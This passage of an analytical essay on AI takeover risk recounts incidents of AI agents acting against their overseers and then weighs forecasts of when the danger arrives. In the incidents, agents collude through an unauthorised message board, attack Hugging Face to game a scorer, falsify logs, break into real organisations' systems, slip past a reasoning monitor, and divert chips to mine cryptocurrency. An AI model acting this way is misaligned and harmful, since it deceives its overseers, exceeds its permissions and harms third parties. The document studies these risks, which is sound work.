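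OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on a test of hacking skill, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The test's creators estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets could not be hacked in the permitted way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another on an internal service they all used. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, so this was a laboratory AI.

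Within hours they had found a way to work out the answers to their tasks. But they expected an automated scorer to read the records of their work and disqualify them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so they could have got full marks by submitting the answers. Their written reasoning shows that they went ahead despite recognising that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

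The agents also did things that are hard to explain as attempts to raise their own scores. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Others acted as recruiters, looking for agents with little of their budget left and pressing them to volunteer. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training had produced this behavior, though one researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. This is weak evidence that a developer could build a manipulator without trying to. However, the recruiters were persuading agents much like themselves that already shared their goal, which is far easier than persuading a suspicious person.

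The episode is stronger evidence against the idea that visible failures lead to timely corrections. According to OpenAI, its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. On 4 July their traffic caused an outage, and OpenAI began a security investigation the next day. It paused some tests, moved to a fresh copy of the affected service, which erased the old messages, and approved a restart on 7 July. By the evening of 8 July, the new agents had found another way to exchange messages.

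The attack faded after a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because some outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, about two days after the agents first got in.

Wijk and colleagues warn that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, some of which were millions of words or word fragments long. Sol was one of the two models that took part in the attack, and the investigators can't rule out that it misled them.

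### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic had smaller accidents during security exercises, when four of its models got into real organisations' computer systems. Each model was told that it had no internet access, but it did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this access to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Anthropic published a detailed assessment in September.

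| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that its target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and got into a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
| Unreleased research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' accounts | Decided it was in a copy of the internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
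| Claude Opus 4.7 | Copied a real company's user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Not yet analysed in depth |

Anthropic at first accepted the models' statements that they had mistaken the internet for a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that they had pursued the task recklessly and that their reasoning had been biased, playing down evidence that would have required them to stop. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because in most reruns from the same point it continued the attack. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time, always after saying that they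 thought, correctly, that the setting was simulated.

Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Nobody had trained Mythos 5 to deceive a monitor, and Anthropic found no sign that it was trying to. An AI can apparently mislead its overseer by accident, at least when the overseer is another AI.

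Anthropic found the first three incidents in six of roughly 141,000 test-run records, or about one run in 23,500. Accidents that rare still happen when a company runs enough tests. They can also go unnoticed for months. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, and Anthropic did not find it until August.

The rate was much higher when testers deliberately provided the access. The UK's AI Security Institute connected Mythos 5 to the internet for a similar exercise, as it usually did at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The two sets of tests used different models and tasks, but the contrast suggests that lack of access had prevented far more of these incidents than the models' restraint had.

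Ordinary work on websites produced milder cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds, including running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms and accessing restricted data. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". It considers these cases much less serious than the break-ins, with minimal effects on the world. In one case, while inventing and carrying out practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police website had marked the tip as spam, and officers learned of it only when Anthropic told them almost twelve weeks later.

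### Seeking resources during training

In the scenario, the AI seeks money and machines for its own purposes, so a model that sought them during training without instructions to do so would be especially relevant evidence. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes the clearest known case. While the team was training an agent called ROME by reinforcement learning, the company's firewall raised a series of alarms. The team traced them to the agent, which had opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted some of the training chips to mining cryptocurrency, although its instructions called for neither.

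That is unprompted resource-seeking by any ordinary definition, and it happened during training. But the team published few details, and nothing it published shows that the agent had a plan for the money or tried to keep it. Reinforcement learning encourages an agent to try many actions, and this agent may have found mining by chance, the way other agents find loopholes in tests. The firewall also caught it, which supports the sceptics' expectation that early attempts will be clumsy.

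Mythos 5 looked for money with a clearer purpose, though in a test rather than in training. To pay for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address, it tried to use credentials for online payment services and searched for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email provider and stopped looking for money. Believers have long argued that an AI with almost any goal will find money useful, and here a model reached that conclusion by itself, although it sought only enough for one small purchase.

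Agents in training seek information more often than money. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), which describes a system for training AI agents, reports that programming agents skipped the work and fetched the finished source code, in some cases from the internet. The developers then closed the loopholes. OpenAI's agents began leaving one another messages in training. They were seeking one another's help, which is a more useful resource because it grows with the number of agents.

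### From a reckless task to a takeover

Unintended access and reckless pursuit of a task are therefore both well documented. There is much weaker evidence for the kind of unintended goal the scenario needs, one that outlasts the task and sets the AI against its developers. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise in its four incidents. In a risk report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model had "dangerous coherent goals", though it had seen the model take misaligned actions to finish its work.

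Training can produce something worse under the right conditions. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an experiment, published by Anthropic in November 2025, in which researchers trained a model on real programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. The model went on to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety tools, none of which the researchers had taught it. But they had told it beforehand about ways to cheat and had chosen tasks where cheating worked, so the result was only partly accidental. The experiment shows that a bad habit in one area can spread to others. This makes an unintended goal more plausible, but it doesn't show that any released model has one.

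No incident involved a sudden leap in an individual model's ability. In the closest case, agents achieved more by cooperating through a message board. Wijk and colleagues think they reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. OpenAI had planned for isolated agents, so the group was more capable than it had prepared for, although no single agent had improved. Cooperation of this kind could surprise a developer again, but it is a different process from recursive self-improvement, and the agents used their extra ability to cheat in a test.

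The incidents also gave no AI lasting power over people. The agents lost their hold on Hugging Face within days, although their intrusion into OpenAI's systems lasted longer. They took what they were seeking from computers and did not need anyone's loyalty or obedience.

Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, is much more pessimistic in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to an AI takeover. Another increase of the same size in the agents' cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness might lead them to set up a rogue deployment, in which copies of themselves keep running inside the company without its knowledge. Cotra expected the most advanced agents to be capable of this within about six months, or by early 2027. The hidden group could then recruit newer models and weaken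 the company's monitoring. As the company handed over more of its work, the group would come to control the development of later AI, and eventually governments and armies might depend on it.

The agents had already done some of the concealment this would require. About 7 per cent of the records investigators examined contained entries that agents had falsified, and all of these entries were small, obvious tests. The agents were trying to fool a scorer, but the same techniques would affect what a human investigator sees, and the agents might have hidden far more if they had been trying to fool people.

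"Halfway" is an impression, though, and the remaining half includes the hardest parts. The agents would need a goal that lasted beyond one test and would have to hide from people who were now looking for them. A commenter on Cotra's post suggests a simpler reading, in which the agents were just trying very hard to complete a task and found that communication and concealment helped. Both readings fit the records, because an agent that will do almost anything to pass a test behaves much like one with larger ambitions until the test is over.

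Cotra's route is also slower than the classic scenario. It would probably take months or longer, because the company has to keep supplying chips, training new models and delegating work while the hidden group grows. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a sudden, decisive takeover with an accumulative catastrophe, in which many smaller disruptions build on one another until they pass a critical threshold. Cotra's story ends in a seizure of power but gets there largely by accumulation, through a series of ordinary failures that nobody fully repairs. It doesn't require an overnight jump in ability or a brilliant speech to a gatekeeper.

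## What the answer says about how soon the danger comes

People who call the danger from AI immediate may mean that it will arrive within a few years, or that it will arrive with little warning. A far-off danger can still require work now if preparing for it would take longer than the warning allows. Suppose preparing for a dangerous AI takes eight years. If the AI arrives in 2045 after one year of clear signs, people who wait for the signs will start seven years too late. If it arrives five years earlier, in 2040, but after ten years of clear signs, they can wait until 2030 to start and still finish with two years to spare.

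### A distant surprise and a near one in plain view

Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive with very little warning, but not necessarily soon. In June 2025 he wrote in *Foom & Doom 1* that nobody knows when the new kind of algorithm he expects will arrive, though he tends to say "probably 5 to 25 years", or between 2030 and 2050. Until at most two years before superintelligence, work on it would resemble probabilistic programming today, a specialised field with a few commercial uses and some enthusiasts that hardly anyone else follows. He doesn't think the difference between 5 and 25 years should change anyone's plans much, since people routinely plan that far ahead when they save for retirement or build infrastructure.

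A commenter on the post applies Christiano's case for gradual progress to the new AI and expects more warning. Developers could make an early, weak version useful by combining it with language models. Programs also took years to pass through the human range at chess and Go. From AlphaZero's record at Go, the commenter estimates that going from a skilled player to far beyond the best human, an improvement of about 5.5 standard deviations on the scale of human players, takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. The commenter expects each tenfold increase in compute to add only about 1.2 standard deviations when AI reaches the level of top humans more generally. At that rate, the same improvement would take about 38,000 times as much compute.

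How much warning this gives depends on how many chips the AI needs at the start. An AI that began on one gaming chip would need 300 chips for a 300-fold increase in computing power, which a small company could rent in a day. Even 38,000 chips would fit inside a large AI company's existing data centres. The commenter thinks that the first version will be so inefficient that it already needs a big cluster, and that its developers will then have to wait for better algorithms or more chips.

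Lifland and colleagues expect the danger much sooner, and in companies that get worldwide attention. In November 2026 they all thought AI that could replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. The leading companies sell their models and publish test results, and Anthropic had just let METR study how fast its research was going. So outsiders have plenty of signs to watch, but on this forecast they have only about a year to act on them.

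### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson argued in 2017 that society as a whole could leave the control of future AI mostly to later generations. His argument has five premises:

1. People who build organisations and complex systems have good reason to keep control of them. If they fail, they lose their investment and may face lawsuits and retaliation.
2. Firms, cities and nations are already more powerful than individuals, and in a sense smarter, yet law, competition, social norms and politics mostly keep them in check. Outsiders manage this without understanding how each one works inside.
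3. The same institutions could cope with AI, unless a local takeoff made one system too powerful for them.
4. A local takeoff is unlikely.
5. Later work will be better informed, because researchers will have real systems to study, and money saved now will pay for more of it.

Hanson admits that these institutions sometimes fail, as in wars and revolutions. He also accepts that people may slowly lose control of the world to AI. Every generation has lost control to the next, and most older people have saved enough for a comfortable retirement. Hanson thinks it would be very hard to keep all future generations under the present one's control, and he is not sure it would be worth doing.

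Hanson restated the case for waiting in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. He said that people in the year 1000 trying to solve nuclear war or social media addiction would have known too little about either to do anything useful. He thought it equally pointless to build a research field long before anyone needed it, and he expected human-level AI to be at least a century away.

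In the interview, Hanson tied both the arrival date of human-level AI and the warning before it to what he calls lumpiness, the extent to which progress comes in a few big steps instead of many small ones. Suppose human-level AI is on average 200 years away. If it depends on a single discovery that could come at any time, the chance is half a per cent a year, or about 2.5 per cent over the next five years, and Hanson agreed that this would justify some work now. If it depends on thousands of small advances, it might arrive 10 per cent earlier or later than expected, but it would almost certainly not arrive within five years. Hanson thought innovation in general was much closer to the second case.

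### Reasons for urgency without a local takeoff

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, answered Hanson with a list of other reasons to hurry:

- People's property rights may not survive once AI is far more capable than they are, even if many AIs advance together.
- An AI with safe goals will probably cost more to design and run. If the first human-level systems lack such goals, safer ones may never catch up.
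- AI's share of the economy could grow slowly by the standards of fast-thinking machines and still leave people very little time to respond.
- Superintelligence may follow soon after human-level AI makes the problem obvious. It could then change people's beliefs and values through propaganda, cults or philosophical arguments, and people would need an equally capable AI to protect them.

Dai's third and fourth reasons are about warning, and would justify early work even if Hanson is right that no single project will outgrow the world. The fourth depends on AI becoming far more persuasive than experiments have shown so far.

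The two also disagreed about whether resources are worth more later. Suppose a donor can pay for safety research now, or invest the money at 5 per cent for twenty years and then spend 2.65 times as much. If better knowledge also makes each pound twice as useful by then, waiting buys 5.3 times as much progress. Even with a 50 per cent chance that a sudden takeoff came first and made the savings useless, waiting would buy more than twice as much progress on average.

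Dai replied that other people would also spend heavily once the danger became obvious. If funding were then ten times as large, and each extra pound achieved a tenth as much, money saved until then would achieve only about half as much progress as money spent now, even with no chance of a sudden takeoff. These figures are invented. A researcher has even less reason to wait, because nobody can save up years of work for later.

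Hanson thought that solving a problem depended mostly on the total resources people put into it, however quickly they spent them. Others in the discussion doubted this, since fifty average physicists could not have replaced Einstein, and fifty Einsteins would not have found general relativity fifty times as fast. Separate teams can each try their own approach, which helps if the problem needs one lucky idea, but much less if each result has to build on the last.

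### How the forecasts have moved

In 2019 Dai quoted an interview in which Christiano estimated about a 15 per cent chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years and about a 35 per cent chance within twenty. Hanson called these "crazy extreme predictions" and said he would happily bet against them. His main evidence was that automation had displaced jobs at a fairly steady rate for at least a century.

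Progress that is gradual by the standards of technology can apparently still leave people very little time. Christiano made the best-known case for gradual progress, yet he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent.

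Others are more cautious. Mowshowitz surveys the new forecasts in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He calls superintelligence in 2027 a real possibility but worries that some people now treat it as the expected outcome. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil debates Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and argues for later dates.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast |
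|---|---|---|
| Hanson | September 2019 | Human-level AI in a century or more |
| Byrnes | June 2025 | A new and far more powerful kind of AI in 5 to 25 years |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI able to replace the best AI researchers likely in 2027; a 35–65 per cent chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | A one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, without a slowdown |
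| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Somewhat less than a 50 per cent chance of AI able to take over AI research in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | More than a 50 per cent chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | About a 20 per cent chance of the same; full automation by 2040 as the median |

None of these forecasts has yet come true, and forecasters often change their minds. In early 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario. They later raised the figure to about 75 per cent. By November, after METR's report, the AI Futures Project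 estimated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario.

The November forecast combines several methods of estimating when AI will be able to replace the best researchers, and their dates run from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of them extrapolate from METR's estimates or from what Anthropic reports about its own work, so they confirm one another less than independent methods would. If Anthropic is unusual, or its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, most of the dates will be wrong in the same direction.

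Even so, Hanson's premise that capable AI is at least a century away now looks very weak. Erdil, the most sceptical of the recent forecasters in the table, expects full automation within the working lives of most people alive today. Hanson was more accurate about lumpiness, because language models have improved fairly steadily. But that steady progress has produced the real systems he wanted researchers to wait for, so his reasoning now seems to support a large effort.

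### Danger without a fast takeoff

Hanson's third premise treats a local takeoff as the main way that AI could escape ordinary institutions. Carlsmith disagrees, and separates five ideas that people often confuse: progress can be fast, break with past trends, leave one group far ahead, or be driven by AI's own research, and a single system can repeatedly improve itself. Each would make the danger worse, but Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on any of them. Chimpanzees have very little power over their future, although no single human rules the world. People could be in the same position if most of the strongest AIs sought power for themselves and did most of the world's science and business.

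A slower process would give more warning. Carlsmith's argument even includes a stage at which AI seeks power in ways that do, for example, more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage, which nobody could miss. He offers three reasons why people might still fail to stop it:

- A repair may remove the symptom and leave the cause. If developers penalise an AI for lying, it may learn to tell only lies that they can't detect.
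- More capable systems are better at predicting what their developers will notice. Bad behaviour may therefore become rarer even if the AI's goals are no better, and people may think they have solved the problem.
- Some companies and governments will accept the risk for profit or military advantage, which puts pressure on the cautious ones to do the same.

Carlsmith compares this with climate change. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments were discussing it by the late 1960s, and scientists began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but emissions remained a problem decades later. The comparison shows that a long warning doesn't guarantee action. OpenAI's agents found a new way to exchange messages within days of a repair, which suggests that Carlsmith's first reason is no guarantee either.

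*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to the same result in which no AI has to plot against anyone. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people for two reasons: people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and these systems need people's work. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is more important because it operates without anyone thinking about it. About 60 per cent of America's national income goes to labour. A state that depends on taxes from workers has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and content, and would have much less reason to if it lived on taxes from AI companies instead.

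This is also a reply to Hanson's second premise. Firms and nations may have stayed under control partly because they consist of people and cannot run without them. If AI can do the work, the comparison between AI and today's organisations is much weaker.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer afford food and energy, from relative disempowerment, in which they stay well off but steadily lose influence over what the economy does. People could easily overlook the second kind. In an invented example, an economy grows by 10 per cent a year for thirty years and becomes about 17 times as large. People's share of income falls from 100 to 10 per cent over the same period, but they still end up about 75 per cent richer, while AI systems direct the other 90 per cent of income.

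Hanson's comfortable retirement looks very much like this. He finds it acceptable, or at least not obviously worth preventing, while Kulveit and colleagues consider it an enormous loss even if living standards never fall. More evidence about takeoff would not settle that part of the disagreement.

Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe involves more visible damage. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises the harms Kasirzadeh expects to reinforce one another: manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one route to such a catastrophe, in which widespread use of AI leads to mass unemployment and leaves people unable to meet their basic needs. Social policy would then have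 to provide much of the protection, since no single faulty AI would be responsible.

Jedlička objects that such scenarios include many feedback loops that make matters worse but leave out public reactions that would slow the process, such as strikes, new political parties or a popular backlash. This is a fair criticism of any prediction that society will slide into disaster without resistance, but it is less fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask why people would not notice and stop the process. They answer that companies made rich by AI would use their money to influence politics and public opinion.

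Jedlička also thinks the expectation of superintelligence could cause a crisis before the technology exists. A rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. Similarly, governments or crowds that expected a rival's AI to dominate them might act first. The earliest danger might then depend on what people believe about a takeoff, even if they are wrong.

### The case for slow adoption

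In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades. They argue that there are separate limits on how fast a method can be invented, turned into products and adopted. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric power, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, which would give institutions time to adapt. They therefore recommend making society more resilient instead of organising policy around superintelligence.

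They later stressed that a normal technology can still be as important as electricity or the internet. In a joint article in November 2025, they and the *AI 2027* team agreed that AI would no longer be a normal technology if developers built and deployed a strong form of general AI within the next decade.

Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform hospitals or courts overnight. It offers much less protection against the fast-takeoff scenario, where the most dangerous use of AI is doing research at an AI company. That use has the shortest delay, because a new model can start the day it is ready, without waiting for customers or regulators.

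### Whether there is only one chance

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that people will get only one chance to give a superintelligence safe goals. Some critics reply that this claim depends on a local takeoff. Without one, developers can release imperfect systems, see how they fail and correct the next version, as they have done with language models. One critic compares this gradual improvement to genetic engineering that makes each generation slightly more able. The enhanced people might eventually hold most of the power, but nobody could point to the first superhuman or to a single decision that put them in charge.

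Defenders answer that there must still be a first AI, or group of AIs, able to defeat everyone else. Developers can learn from the failures of weaker systems, but they don't gain experience with an AI that could win. Practice with safe systems may therefore leave developers unprepared for the dangerous one, however slowly they reach it.

Both arguments are sound but incomplete. Sable's rise takes three years in the book's story, so the story doesn't depend on a fast takeoff, but it does depend on one AI staying ahead of all the others. If many AIs of similar strength watched one another, people could learn from one AI's failed takeover how to prevent the next, provided the other AIs were willing to help. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect those AIs to have bad goals too.

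### The point of no return

People may also lose control before they notice. Mowshowitz separates the time when an AI gains a particular ability from several later events, including effects on the physical world, AI's takeover of AI research, visible rule by AI, and everyone's death. The point of no return, after which people's decisions can no longer change the outcome, could come long before AI is visibly in charge. Mowshowitz thinks people could pass it in 2027 but probably won't.

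Economic growth could be a very late warning. Christiano once defined a slow takeoff by how long world output takes to double, but growth shows only how widely people use a technology. An AI might gain decisive power over its opponents before businesses adopt enough AI to affect growth statistics. Companies may even produce less for a while as they reorganise around a major new technology.

European colonialism shows that power can shift without an economic boom. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and other societies would have found it very hard to reverse this. World output did not begin to grow much faster until about 1850. The victims of conquest could still see what was happening without economic statistics. Christiano has answered that developers can turn AI into products much faster than people could with earlier inventions, so he still expects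 growth to accelerate before power shifts.

Even before any AI rebels, people in a large laboratory could also lose the option of slowing down. Christiano told Patel that leading companies' security is too weak to prevent the theft of a very powerful model, or of the methods for building it. If a rival stole either, the original developer could pause its own work but not the rival's. Christiano therefore wants companies to protect their models and methods before they make further progress on algorithms.

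### Preparing for different amounts of warning

Mowshowitz argues that a plan should allow for superintelligence arriving in 2027 and include a fallback in case progress takes longer. A plan should likewise allow for the danger coming with or without warning. Byrnes wants researchers to work out how to give brain-like AI safe goals, and how to test it in isolation, while the algorithm still looks unimportant. He doubts that the new AI could help much with this work, because he thinks any system clever enough to help could more easily invent superintelligence.

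Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, or at least much slower development, followed by an international agreement. That could work if building superintelligence takes a few enormous data centres, but it would do little if tens of thousands of small groups could build it. If people instead lose influence gradually, they will need ways to measure how much they still have, and laws to protect it while voters and workers can still get them passed.

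| How the danger arrives | Warning to expect | Who can act | Work to do in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suddenly, in one small project | From none to about two years, in a field few people follow | The developers, and safety researchers who started early; governments hardly at all | Ways to give a new kind of AI safe goals; secure tests for it |
| Fast, in large laboratories | Months to a few years of faster research, visible incidents and published tests | The companies, their governments and outside evaluators | Protection against theft; agreements on when and how to slow down; checks on AI used inside the companies |
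| Gradually, throughout society | Years or decades, though rising prosperity may hide the loss | Voters, legislators, courts, employers and workers | Measures of people's influence; incomes that don't depend on jobs; limits on what AI may decide |
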